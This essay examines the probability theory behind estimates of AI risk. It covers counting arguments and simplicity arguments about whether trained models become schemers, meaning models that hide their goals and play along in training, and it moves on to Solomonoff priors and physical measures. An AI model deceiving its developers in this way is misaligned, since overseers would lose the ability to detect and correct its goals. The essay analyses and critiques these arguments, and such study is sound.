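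Belrose and Pope count the possible outcomes for a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. With leading zeros allowed, there are 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁸ pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is 19,999 to the power of 10⁸, which has about 430 million digits. The network trained on 992 problems. The number of assignments that get all of those right is 19,999 to the power of (10⁸ − 992), because they can give any answer to every other problem. Belrose and Pope found that the share of these assignments that also get more than half of the other problems right was too small for standard software to calculate. A rough estimate is one in a number with 185 million digits, yet the real network did generalise.

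The overfitting argument also implies that wider networks should do worse, since they can compute more functions and most of those are bad. But Belrose and Pope report that in practice wider networks usually generalise better if developers adjust the settings for the network's size.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Some of them had weights quite close to those of a normally trained network, which scored 98.5%. So bad solutions exist near the good ones, but ordinary training avoids them.

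This is strong evidence against the strict argument's assumption that training picks evenly among everything that fits the data. Belrose and Pope think it also defeats the hazy argument. For years, researchers could have argued that because there were many ways to overfit, the possibility deserved substantial weight unless someone explained why training would avoid it. Many did wrongly expect large networks to overfit.

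### Which variables are basic?

Belrose and Pope trace the error in both arguments to the principle of indifference. They say dice and coins don't support the principle, because people chose or designed those objects to give even results. If we applied the principle to the angle at which a die comes to rest, we would expect the die to balance on a corner sometimes.

Belrose and Pope also consider a restriction that the philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed to save the principle of indifference. If one variable explains another, we should apply indifference only to the first and derive the second's probabilities from it. Belrose and Pope don't accept the restriction, but they think it would help the case of people who worry about scheming. If a model had a separate "goal slot" whose contents drove the rest of its behaviour, its goals would explain its behaviour. One could then be indifferent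 between goals without being indifferent between behaviours, and the parallel with overfitting would fail.

They deny that models will work this way. They think a model learns many habits that suit different contexts, and that when we talk about its goal, we are summarising the resulting behaviour. They add that keeping a goal separate from the machinery that pursues it is inefficient, because the model has to store information that its present goal never uses. An explicit objective inside a system also may not describe what the system does. In their example, a hospital program generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They expect that if the program generates more plans, it will probably pick something silly, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating, rather than a plot to blackmail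 the hospital's administrator.

Carlsmith replied that goals do explain some behaviour. For example, he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there and knows the flight will take him, and a capable model might plan in the same way.

Huemer's rule makes it unnecessary to settle this dispute. Even if a model has a goal slot, the recipe and the seed explain its goal. Anyone who follows the rule should work out the probabilities of goals from the recipe and the seed, rather than assuming all goals are equally likely. This case against the strict argument is simpler than Belrose and Pope's, and it works even if they are wrong about how models think.

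### What a correct count would count

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger defended counting. In his view, the overfitting argument fails because it counts functions, while a proper count has to use the network's own prior, which is the probability of each function given how networks represent functions. Many different settings of the weights can compute the same function. If the training points lie on a straight line, for example, a great many programs draw that line, so it is wrong to say that there is only one way to learn it and a vast number of ways to memorise the points.

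Another participant illustrated this with computer files. Suppose a network is like a file of 8 million bits, and any bits its program doesn't need can take any value. Memorising the training examples uses half the file, which leaves 4 million bits free, including those that determine the answers to new questions. A program that follows the real pattern might need only 8,000 bits, which leaves 7,992,000 free. There are then 2³⁹⁹²⁰⁰⁰ times as many files that follow the pattern as files that memorise, so counting files predicts that networks generalise. This way of counting favours simple programs, for reasons that need a separate argument.

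One of the essay's two authors agreed that it is reasonable to look at settings of the weights, but declined to call this a counting argument, because the right weighting comes from the distribution developers draw the starting weights from, not from treating every setting as equally likely. Hubinger thought that nobody understood the space of weights well enough to do the count. The two sides disagreed more about what to believe without a count than about which count would be valid.

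The same counting gives no obvious result for scheming. A model that shares its developers' aim needs bits to specify that aim. A schemer can leave its goal almost to chance, but it needs machinery for recognising that it is in training and playing along. If the aim takes 300 bits and the machinery 100, schemers outnumber the others by 2²⁰⁰ to 1, and if the figures are swapped, they are outnumbered by the same ratio. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that any very capable model will have most of that machinery anyway, which would raise the proportion of schemers. But nobody has measured either quantity, and an error of a few dozen bits would change the odds by a factor of billions.

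Another commenter brings up a trained agent that Langosco and colleagues studied in a video game. During training, the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of going for the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. Countless strange policies other than collecting coins would also have fitted those few examples, but the agent learned none of them. The reply was that this agent was far too simple to scheme. A model that understands its training could get every example right with almost any goal, so moving the coin wouldn't rule those goals out. This difference between scheming and overfitting limits what the success of ordinary training can show.

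### How much should a rough count weigh?

Carlsmith defended the hazy argument with another restaurant example. Suppose Bob went out to eat in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all we know, it seems reasonable to assign a high probability to his having eaten Chinese food. Then we learn that last week he went golfing in a town with a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. Counting leisure activities would have misled us, but Carlsmith doesn't think we should therefore stop expecting a Chinese restaurant. Similarly, he thinks it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously before the evidence came in, and that its absence doesn't by itself make scheming improbable.

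Anyone arguing from overfitting to scheming would have to identify the feature that makes training prefer networks that generalise, then show that schemers lack it. Carlsmith thinks an obvious candidate is simplicity, which might favour schemers.

Carlsmith is right that one failed count doesn't discredit every other. But the restaurant example is more persuasive than it should be. A town has a thousand Chinese restaurants because many people there eat Chinese food, so their number is evidence about what a typical resident like Bob enjoys. The number of possible goals isn't evidence of this kind, because demand for a goal doesn't create more versions of it. Goals also lack a natural unit to count, unlike restaurants, and Carlsmith notes that the space of goals may be infinite, in which case it would need a measure rather than a count.

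The hazy argument is still a fair answer to someone who dismisses scheming without giving a reason, because it shows that scheming doesn't depend on one peculiar goal. However, it doesn't establish whether "substantial weight" means a probability of 2% or 60%.

Belrose and Pope have a similar problem in the other direction when they conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously in future systems is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to give scheming a high probability, but a probability this low needs evidence that training actively avoids schemers. They mention some evidence about what training favours, and their figure depends much more on that evidence than on the faults of the principle of indifference.

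### Bertrand's problem and friendly goals

In May 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong applied Bertrand's problem to the goals of superintelligent AI. Its author argued that "random" means nothing until we know how the sampling works. Counting goals requires projecting complicated minds onto a simpler space, which distorts sizes, just as the Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. The author accepted that counts provide some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how developers train models.

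A commenter replied that we don't need to know the correct way to divide up the space, because friendly goals are rare under nearly every division. A division that made them common would need very specific information built into it. For example, of all the possible weight settings for a gigantic network, a tiny fraction would produce a superintelligence, and only a tiny fraction of those would produce a friendly one.

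The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, with the same weakness, and compared it to a case in biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs, since most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Yet evolution produced intelligent animals with legs without much difficulty.

The commenter is right that Bertrand's problem doesn't force us to choose a measure if every reasonable one gives roughly the same answer, and the claim that friendly goals are rare in an unfiltered space may well hold under all of them. But a training run adds the kind of specific information the commenter says is missing, including an enormous amount of human writing and a reward that developers designed. In the commenter's illustrative numbers, the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly is about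 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹. It rises to about 20% if the network began with ordinary pretraining, and to perhaps 50% after post-training. The commenter agrees that almost all of this increase depends on judgements about training. A starting point of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ could have led to the same 50%.

### Counting seeds

*Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) argues that indifference is safe if we apply it at the level where the randomisation happens. In a training run, that level is the seed. If a developer is indifferent between seeds, the probability of each outcome is its seed fraction, θ, however anyone divides up goals or scores, but she doesn't know θ.

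If she tries to be indifferent about θ as well, Bertrand's problem recurs. A flat prior over θ gives her a probability of 1/2 that the run succeeds. Her colleague instead puts a flat prior over θ², the chance that two runs would both succeed, and gets 2/3.

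## Can simplicity supply the odds?

Indifference gives every possibility the same probability, but Occam's razor, which goes back to the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, favours the simplest explanation that fits the facts. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff turned this rule into a prior over everything a computer could print, which would include the record of every training run.

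### Random bits as programs

Solomonoff's prior is defined using a universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can run. It reads its program from a tape, one bit at a time, and never goes back. If fair coin tosses determine the bits on the tape, a particular three-bit program comes up with probability 1/8, and a particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ).

The prior probability of a string of bits x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x:

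M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum M(x) runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. The length of the shortest program that outputs x is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). That program contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the sum, so M(x) is at least that large.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the example of sending someone the first ten billion digits of π. The digits' frequencies look random, so a code based on frequencies needs more than 33 billion bits. But a short program can print all the digits by adding up a series, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny.

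Bédard also describes a flaw in Solomonoff's first version. If the computer ignores whatever follows a working program, every longer tape that starts with that program seems to count as another program. There are 2ⁿ ways to add n bits, and each resulting tape has 2^(−n) of the original weight, so every extra length adds the same amount and the sum is infinite. The solution is to require that no program in the sum is the beginning of another, which keeps the total from exceeding 1. For example, if the only programs were 0, 10, 110 and 111, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1.

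The probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the string x with a 1 added to the end. To use this for her run, the developer could write everything she knows about training, followed by the results of earlier runs, as one string. She would then ask for the probability that the next bit is the one that means "reaches 800".

### Why the predictions converge

Suppose a program of 100 bits generates an endless sequence. M gives every opening stretch of that sequence a probability of at least 2^(−100). This probability is the product of the probabilities M gives each bit, given the bits before it. Each time M gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, the product falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 100 times in the whole sequence.

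A similar result holds for sources that involve chance, such as a biased coin, as long as a computer could calculate their probabilities. The error at each step can be measured as the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. According to Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), the expected total of these squared errors over all time is at most about 0.35 times the number of bits needed to describe the source, plus a constant. An endless sum of squares can stay finite only if its terms shrink to zero, so the predictions approach the true probabilities. Hutter concludes that Solomonoff solved the problem of predicting sequences, if we ignore the amount of computation required.

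Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that this vindicates Occam's razor. The proof works because every computable source has positive weight, whether or not the simple ones have more. The computer's input could also come from flips of a biased coin. A program's weight would then no longer depend on its length alone, but the resulting prior would still belong to the same family.

### Changing the language

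The length of a program depends on the language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two standard universal computers U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

Someone can write a translator that lets machine U run machine V's programs, and put it in front of V's shortest program for x. The translator's length doesn't depend on x. If the shortest programs have billions of bits, a translator of ten thousand bits adds little to their length.

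The choice of language matters much more in a single case. Suppose two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well and each takes 50 bits in one language, so their prior odds are even. In another language, the first still takes 50 bits but the second takes 60, which makes the prior odds 2¹⁰ (1,024) to 1 in favour of the first. Ten bits is little more than one character of ordinary text. Sterkenburg points out that the invariance theorem is reassuring only if one chooses the two computers first and then lets the string grow. For a given string, a suitable choice of computers can make the difference in complexity as large as one likes.

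*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates this with a string of ten zeros. On a "natural" machine, the program that prints zeros forever is shorter than the program that prints ten zeros and then ones, so another zero is likely. On a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter, so the prediction is a one.

Defenders of the theory reply that priors based on different machines almost surely converge as data accumulate, by the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. But nobody can use any of these priors exactly, because no program can calculate K for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. Writing the number one million takes only about 40 bits, and the search instructions have a fixed length. For a large enough threshold, the second program would be shorter than the complexity of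 the string it printed, which is impossible.

The usual answer is to approximate, for example by giving up the search for shorter programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that this undermines the first reply. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence in which the predictor gives each next bit a probability of at most a half, so the predictor never learns the sequence. Two approximations can fail on different sequences, in which case they may never agree, and more data may even increase their disagreement.

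*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests a more practical remedy, which is to encode all existing scientific knowledge in front of the string. This makes the string long enough that the choice of machine hardly affects predictions. It should help with the benchmark bet, because the developer's knowledge includes many scores that show patterns. It helps less with scheming if the hypotheses she wants to compare all fit that knowledge equally well.

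### Penalising slow programs

Solomonoff's prior ignores running time. A program of 100 bits that needs longer than the age of the universe to print anything has twice the weight of a 101-bit program that finishes in a second. In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior, which penalises slow programs as well as long ones. In a simple version, a program that takes t steps has the weight

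2^(−ℓ) / t

so doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. Compare a 100-bit program that takes 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, with a 120-bit program that takes 2¹⁰. By length alone, the first is about a million times as probable. With the penalty for time, the second is 1,024 times as probable. A computer can also calculate this prior as precisely as anyone wants, since all the programs that take more than t steps add at most 1/t to the total.

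### Do schemers have simpler goals?

The counting argument is based on the number of goals that could lead a model to scheme, and a related argument is based on the length of the simplest such goal. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argues that because schemers can earn as much reward as models that share their developers' aim, the result depends on training's inductive bias, its tendency to reach some solutions before others that fit equally well.

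He gives the example of a network that learns to sort blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. It could use either colour or shape, but when testers swap the colours, they find that it has always learned to use colour. If training generally settles on the simplest model that fits, whatever path it takes, then we should ask whether schemers are simpler.

A model could contain a complete description of its developers' aim, which would take many bits, or a shorter pointer to where that aim appears in its knowledge of the world. The pointer has to be exact, though. Hubinger compares a model with such a pointer to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but may be a person. A schemer can have whatever long-term goal is shortest to write down, and it can work out from its general knowledge that performing well in training serves that goal. All the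 models need this general knowledge, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

Suppose the pointer takes 40 bits, and a schemer's goal and its link to good performance take 35 together. A prior that halves with every extra bit then gives odds of 32 to 1 in favour of the schemer. But the bit counts and the language they are measured in are both invented. In a language with a short word for what the developers want, the pointer might take 30 bits, and the odds would be 32 to 1 against the schemer. A speed prior might also count against schemers, because they have to keep working out how to look good.

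Critics of the argument object that gradient descent works on a network of fixed size and doesn't search through programs of different lengths, so "simple" has to mean simple for that network. A rule that takes little code to write can still be hard for a network to learn. For example, a single line of code can check whether certain positions in a long string hold an odd number of ones, but this rule is very hard to learn from examples by gradient descent when the positions aren't given.

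One reply is that the analysis also works for programs of a fixed size if we count free bits, as in the example of the computer files. This is reasonable, but the comparison then depends on how networks store goals, and researchers who have measured networks' bias toward simple functions were mostly not measuring goals. The factor of two per bit would also need evidence, because it comes from the coin tosses in Solomonoff's construction. If each bit of simplicity made a solution only 1.1 times as likely in a real training run, an advantage of five bits would give odds of 1.6 to 1 instead of 32 to 1.

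### Two frameworks, one history

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a post from February 2026, argues against precise odds on an AI catastrophe because such odds depend on the choice of language. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks converge on it, given the evidence. The risk of an asteroid impact is canonical because everyone accepts the same mechanics and routine observations keep correcting the estimate.

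The post contrasts two ways of thinking about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, answered with a parable in which people welcome an incoming asteroid because it might make them immortal. The post treats the two outlooks as programming languages that give short descriptions to different futures. It doesn't claim that either man reasons this way, and it notes that Bostrom's paper considers probabilities of doom from 1% to 99% without defending any one of them.

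The central claim is that the history of AI so far fits both frameworks equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them stays close to 1 and the posterior odds stay close to the prior odds. The author calls this evidential screening.

One might expect a mixture of many models to soften the disagreement. The post's answer is that a change of language can make a whole cluster of models simpler or more complex at once. Let h be the probability of catastrophe in the high-risk cluster and l the probability in the low-risk cluster. Suppose each framework favours its own cluster by b bits, and the evidence can shift the odds by at most d bits, where d is less than b. If we leave out models that belong to neither cluster, the post's lower bound on the difference between the two totals becomes

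difference ≥ (h − l) × (1 − 2 / (1 + 2^(b−d)))

With h = 0.9, l = 0.1 and evidence that fits both clusters equally well, the totals are:

| Advantage each framework gives its own cluster | Total if it favours high risk | Total if it favours low risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 bit | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 5 bits | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 10 bits | 0.90 | 0.10 |

In the third row, for example, the favoured cluster has 32/33 of the weight, so the higher total is 0.9 × 32/33 + 0.1 × 1/33, or about 0.88.

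The author denies that this permits every possible number, since the invariance theorem also caps the difference. The two frameworks' odds can't differ by more bits than the combined length of the translators between their languages. The cap is correct but allows almost anything. Translators with a combined length of 20 bits would already allow the last row of the table, and a translator between two real programming languages takes thousands of bits. The totals stay between 0.1 and 0.9 because those two figures were chosen for the clusters.

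### Does the evidence fit both?

The bound follows from Bayes' theorem if the likelihood ratio is close to 1, but the post doesn't prove that the ratio is. The post even claims that a thousand years of safe AI would not outweigh the priors. Suppose the high-risk view implies a 2% chance of catastrophe every year and the low-risk view a 0.01% chance. Ten safe years would have a probability of 0.82 under the high-risk view and 0.999 under the low-risk view, which is weak evidence. For a thousand safe years, the probabilities would be about 2 in a billion and 0.90, which is overwhelming evidence for the low-risk view. The claim holds only if the high-risk view implies no danger until AI passes some threshold that it hasn't yet passed.

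A reader of the post asked about a planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose inhabitants see one the size of the Moon approaching. They could work out the danger from physics. The author agreed, because nobody there disputes the mechanism, but replied that people do dispute the mechanism in the case of AI. People can still gather evidence about a disputed mechanism by testing its parts. Someone who expects catastrophe because they think training produces models that seek power is making claims about training, some of which can be tested now.

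Even weak evidence of this kind adds up. Suppose an observation has a probability of 0.6 on the high-risk view and 0.4 on the other, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Nine such observations, independent of one another under either view, multiply the odds on the high-risk view by about 38. The totals of 0.88 and 0.12 become 0.90 and 0.54. After eighteen observations, they are 0.90 and 0.88.

The post anticipates this objection by arguing that the same news can move the two sides in opposite directions. If a new AI model finds many security holes, one side sees abilities growing faster than control, while the other sees a warning that will prompt regulation. The gap between them might then fluctuate instead of closing. People do disagree in this way, but the post's own mathematics limits when they can. As its appendix states, the likelihood ratio between two fully specified models is the same in every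 language. Opposite reactions are therefore possible only if the two sides put different models in their clusters or haven't worked out what their models imply.

The assumption is more convincing for scheming than for AI catastrophe in general, because passing behavioural tests may hardly change the odds that a model is scheming. Researchers could still tell the hypotheses apart by examining the network's internals, if they knew what each kind of model would look like inside.

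### Agreeing on the evidence in advance

The post's remedy is for rivals to agree on a precursor, an observable event that would have to come before the catastrophe. Its examples include an AI system acquiring $100 million worth of illicit computing resources by itself and, for pandemics, sustained transmission between people. The rivals must also agree beforehand on whether the event would raise or lower the risk.

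For a strictly necessary precursor, this second agreement is automatic. If D is the disaster and E is an event that must come first, then

P(D | E) = P(D) / P(E)

Dividing P(D) by a probability can't make it smaller, so learning only that E has happened can't lower the risk. The rivals need to settle how probable E is on each view. Their agreement about the direction in which E moves the risk matters for merely suggestive events, such as the discovery of security holes.

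Suppose the high-risk cluster gives a precursor a probability of 0.5 within two years, and the low-risk cluster gives it 0.05. If it happens, the odds change by a factor of ten, and the totals of 0.88 and 0.12 become 0.90 and 0.29. If it doesn't, they become 0.86 and 0.11. One precursor leaves a wide gap, but if three of this strength all happened, and were independent in the same sense as before, the totals would become 0.90 and 0.88. The proposal is useful even for people who reject the rest of the post, because it prevents either side from deciding what a result means after seeing it.

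### What counts as "permanent loss"?

The post's other main result is that two people with identical priors who agree about what will happen can still give different probabilities of an existential catastrophe if they define it differently. Many writers define it as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys the alternatives, including a definition based on lost expected value.

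Permanence is also hard to detect. A program that reads a simulated future and reports whether the loss in it is permanent has to stop and answer at some point. A recovery could begin just after it answers "permanent", or a loss that lasts forever could begin just after it answers "not permanent", so every such program gets some possible futures wrong. The post also argues that reducing the error takes extra bits of specification that neither computation nor data can provide.

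The author concludes that any precise percentage for such an event is an illusion, but the theorem is too weak to support this. The error it guarantees can halve with each bit of the program's length, so for a 1,000-bit program it may be as small as about 2^(−1000), apart from a constant factor. An error that small would not affect any estimate that people make. Setting a deadline also avoids the problem, as in "fewer than a million people will be alive in 2100".

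The result doesn't apply to either of the developer's bets, because both concern the model that exists when the run ends, not the endless future.

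## Can physics supply a prior for a system of which there is only one?

The principle of indifference needs a list of possibilities, and a simplicity prior needs a programming language. Someone has to choose the list or the language, and the resulting probabilities depend on that choice. Physicists, who also reason about systems whose exact state is unknown, have two methods that might make the choice unnecessary. The older method uses the laws of motion to determine how much weight each possibility gets. The newer one measures the information in an individual state without treating that state as one of a collection.

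### A gas in a box

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules. Its exact state consists of the position and momentum (mass times velocity) of every molecule. Physicists treat each possible state as a point in phase space, which has six dimensions per molecule. The laws of mechanics determine the path the point follows as the molecules move and collide.

The Liouville measure of a set of states is its volume in phase space. If we follow every state in the set for a second, the region they occupy may stretch into long, thin filaments, but its volume doesn't change. This makes volume a tempting basis for a prior. If someone spreads her probability evenly by volume at one moment, the laws of motion will keep it even, so it doesn't matter which moment she picks.

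Each way of assigning the molecules to the two halves of the box takes up the same volume of possible states. With 100 molecules, about 96% of these arrangements have between 40 and 60 on the left. With 10²² molecules, the typical departure from an even split is about one part in 10¹¹. A property is typical if the states that have it fill nearly all of the available volume. An almost even split is typical in this sense, and so is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution of molecular speeds. Someone who considers equal volumes equally probable can therefore predict that a single box will have both properties.

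This prior works despite being crude. An exact description of the gas would take something like 10²³ pairs of numbers, and an experimenter usually has only two or three numbers, such as the energy and the volume. But Buck and Merchant (2015), in *Probabilistic Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, point out that experimenters record only results they can reproduce. If two or three measurements are enough to reproduce a result, the remaining details can't matter to it. Practically all the possible states must then look alike on a large scale, and averaging over them merely prevents the accidental choice of an unusual one.

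Volume alone doesn't justify the prediction, though. Valentini (2019), in *Foundations of statistical mechanics and the status of the Born rule*, endorses an objection by the philosopher Jos Uffink. The gas follows a single path, and a path through phase space has no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. The gas therefore spends its whole history in a set of zero volume, however large the rest of phase space is. To explain why gases spread out, we have to study how they move. Barbour, Koslowski and Mercati (2015), in *Entropy and the Typicality of Universes*, credit the successful prediction to such studies and to an immense body of experimental data. People trust the Liouville measure for gases because it has worked for many separate boxes of gas.

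### Counting universes

In the 1980s, Gary Gibbons, Stephen Hawking and John Stewart adapted the Liouville measure to whole histories of the universe. They wanted to count each history only once, even though it passes through many states. They also required the measure to depend only on the laws of motion, not on the labels chosen for times or fields.

Gibbons and Turok (2008), in *The Measure Problem in Cosmology*, used this measure to estimate the probability of inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion that many cosmologists think occurred in the universe's first fraction of a second. Inflation would explain why space is so flat and why the universe looks so similar in every direction. Cosmologists count it in e-folds, each of which stretches distances by a factor of e (about 2.7), and realistic models need at least 50 or 60. Gibbons and Turok took simple models in which a single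 field drives the expansion and applied the principle of indifference to the possible histories. They found that the probability of N e-folds is roughly e^(−3N), which is about 1 in 10⁷⁸ for 60 e-folds.

The number is so small because universes that inflate for a long time all end up in nearly the same state. Going backwards from the end of inflation, a small departure from the perfectly inflating history grows by a factor of e³, about 20, for every e-fold, until it is so large that the universe is not inflating. Each extra e-fold therefore requires the final state to be about 20 times closer to the perfect one. The measure is symmetric in time, so a long deflation is just as improbable.

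In 2002 Lev Kofman, Andrei Linde and Viatcheslav Mukhanov had reached the opposite conclusion. They started with a universe at the Planck density, where known physics breaks down, and gave equal probability to every way of dividing the field's energy between kinetic and potential energy. All but about one in a million of the resulting histories inflated. Gibbons and Turok object that this calculation ignores the growth of space, so the answer would depend on the density at which one applied it. They also doubt that the young universe had time to even out its energy. However, they concede that their own method would make most histories inflate if they applied it early enough.

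This is surprising, because the attraction of the measure was that it doesn't depend on time. But the total measure is infinite, because flat universes come in every size and their number grows without limit as volume increases. Hawking and Don Page had found that the inflating and non-inflating histories both have infinite measure, so the ratio between them is undefined. To get a finite answer, Gibbons and Turok treat universes as the same if they are too flat for any observation to tell them apart. This effectively limits their size, and the answer depends on when the limit is applied.

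As a toy example, suppose there are two kinds of universe, A and B. At an early date, there are equally many of each kind up to any given volume, and that number is proportional to the volume. By a later date, every A has grown a thousandfold and every B has stayed the same size. Someone who counts only universes with a volume of at most 1 finds equal numbers of As and Bs at the early date. At the later date, she counts the same Bs but only those As that started with a volume of at most 1/1,000, so she finds a thousand Bs for every A. Sixty e-folds of inflation multiply the volume of space by e¹⁸⁰, so the choice of date can change the odds on inflation by a similar factor.

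Gibbons and Turok prefer the late date, partly because the early one makes the result depend strongly on the size limit. They also see no reason to decide at the Planck time, rather than today, which universes count as different. These preferences are reasonable, but they aren't evidence about how universes begin. Gibbons and Turok admit they have no argument that their measure is unique or even physically relevant. The molecules of a gas collide until the gas reaches equilibrium, but no known process lets whole universes interact in this way.

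Odds of 1 in 10⁷⁸ are therefore much too extreme to use as a degree of belief. Suppose someone is almost convinced by the late count but gives a probability of one in a million to the early count, on which inflation is nearly certain. Her overall probability for inflation is then about one in a million, and almost all of it comes from her doubt about the measure rather than from the figure of 1 in 10⁷⁸.

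### Does one universe have a probability?

Ellis (2008), in *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology*, regards the uniqueness of the universe as the main difference between cosmology and the other sciences. Nobody can alter how the universe began or start a second one for comparison. He suggests that probability may make no sense for such an object, and von Mises would have agreed. The physicists Detlef Dürr and Stefan Teufel go further and call an ensemble (an imaginary collection) of universes meaningless for physics.

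Valentini replies that cosmologists routinely test such ensembles. Satellites have measured slight differences in temperature across the cosmic microwave background, radiation that dates from about 400,000 years after the big bang. Cosmologists treat this pattern as one draw from a theoretical ensemble of skies and have ruled out whole classes of models whose ensembles fit it poorly.

They can do this because one sky contains many comparable parts. The pattern is a sum of ripples of different sizes, labeled by a number l that is larger for finer ripples. Each l has 2l + 1 separate strengths. If no direction in space is special, these all have the same average in the ensemble, so their average in our sky estimates it. On the usual assumption that the strengths follow a bell curve, the typical relative error is √(2/(2l + 1)), which is 63% for the broad ripples with l = 2 but only 3% for l =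 1,000. Better telescopes can't reduce the 63%, because we can observe only one sky and it has only five strengths to average at l = 2.

Valentini adds that the mathematics is the same whether we regard the ensemble as a degree of belief or as a real collection of distant regions of space. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a single universe can't test any probability. But it works only for features that recur within the universe, and it relies on judging directions to be exchangeable.

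A finished AI model also has many comparable parts. Its answers to 1,000 questions are good evidence of how often it will answer similar questions correctly. But it reaches 800 only once, and it either is or isn't a schemer. Testing it for longer still gives a sample of only one model.

### Which measure makes a history typical?

Valentini defends ensembles, but he rejects the idea that one measure shows which initial conditions were likely. He criticizes a school of physicists who work on pilot-wave theory, a deterministic version of quantum mechanics in which particles always have definite positions. They choose a particular measure over the possible initial positions of everything in the universe, and by that measure nearly all initial conditions lead to the statistics that experimenters observe. Valentini points out that by a different measure, nearly all initial conditions lead to different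 statistics.

The same thing happens with coin tosses. If every sequence of a million tosses has the same weight, nearly all the weight belongs to sequences with about half heads. If we instead double a sequence's weight for every head in it, nearly all the weight belongs to sequences with about two-thirds heads. The sequences that are typical under either weighting have negligible total weight under the other.

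Defenders of the school reply that their measure is special because the dynamics preserve its form, while the form of a rival measure would change over time. Valentini doesn't see why a convenient property of later motion should determine how the universe began. His objection applies to any prior derived from the laws of motion, including the Liouville measure. Someone who uses a preserved measure will give consistent odds at different times, but those odds could all be wrong. He concludes that we can learn the initial conditions only by observation, as we learn the position of the Moon.

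Barbour and colleagues accept much of this criticism but still use an even measure for a whole universe. Their model universe consists of point masses that attract one another by gravity. In every history, the masses are most disordered at one moment and form clusters in both directions of time away from it. Since nothing outside the universe could serve as a ruler, they ignore its overall size and count only its shapes. This makes the total measure finite, so they need no size limit and avoid the conflict between early and late dates.

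A prediction about one box of gas rests on experience with many others, but there is only one universe to observe. They call observing it a one-off test and say they have no accumulated empirical justification for the principle of indifference, which they offer as a conjecture that observations might refute. The laws of motion don't fully determine their measure either, because the last step needs a way of measuring distances between shapes, and they choose the simplest one they can think of.

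The developer could likewise treat a prior for benchmark scores as a bold guess to check against results. She could make a similar guess about scheming, but she couldn't check it.

### Training does not preserve volume

A more basic obstacle to using this method for a training run is that gradient descent doesn't preserve volume among the weights. Suppose a model has a single weight w, its loss is w²/2 and the learning rate is 0.1. Each step subtracts a tenth of w, so after 100 steps, all the starting values between −1 and 1 have ended up between about −0.00003 and 0.00003. Probability spread evenly over the starting range would end up packed into that tiny interval, so it matters whether we spread it evenly before or after training.

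The computer as a physical object does obey Liouville's theorem, at least in classical physics. When a program overwrites an old weight, the lost information ends up in the motion of molecules in the chip and the surrounding air. Phase-space volume is preserved only for this larger system as a whole, and that doesn't determine how to weight the finished models.

### The information in a single state

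In 1989 the physicist Wojciech Zurek proposed a quantity that doesn't require an ensemble for everything. He called it physical entropy. If d is the data that an observer holds about a system, then

physical entropy = H + K(d)

where H is the information she still lacks about the system's exact state, in bits, and K(d) is the length of the shortest program that prints her data.

Schack (1994), in *Algorithmic information and simplicity in statistical physics*, explains why both terms are necessary. Each bit an observer learns about a gas lets her extract a little more work from it, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. But she has to store what she learns and eventually erase it, and by a principle due to the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing a bit takes at least as much energy as she gained from learning it. She therefore can't run an engine just by observing the gas, as the molecule-sorting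 demon that James Clerk Maxwell imagined in the nineteenth century seemed able to do. She can save energy by compressing her notes before she erases them, and K(d) is their shortest possible length.

Suppose a gas could be in any of 2^1,000,000 equally probable states, so that H is a million bits. When the observer learns the state, H falls to zero. If the molecules have no pattern, the shortest description of the state is about a million bits long, so the total of H and the description length is roughly unchanged. If she finds them in a pattern that she can describe in 1,000 bits, the total has fallen by 999,000 bits, and she can extract work. But fewer than 2^1,000 states have descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, so the probability of finding one is below 2^(−999,000), and on average she gains nothing.

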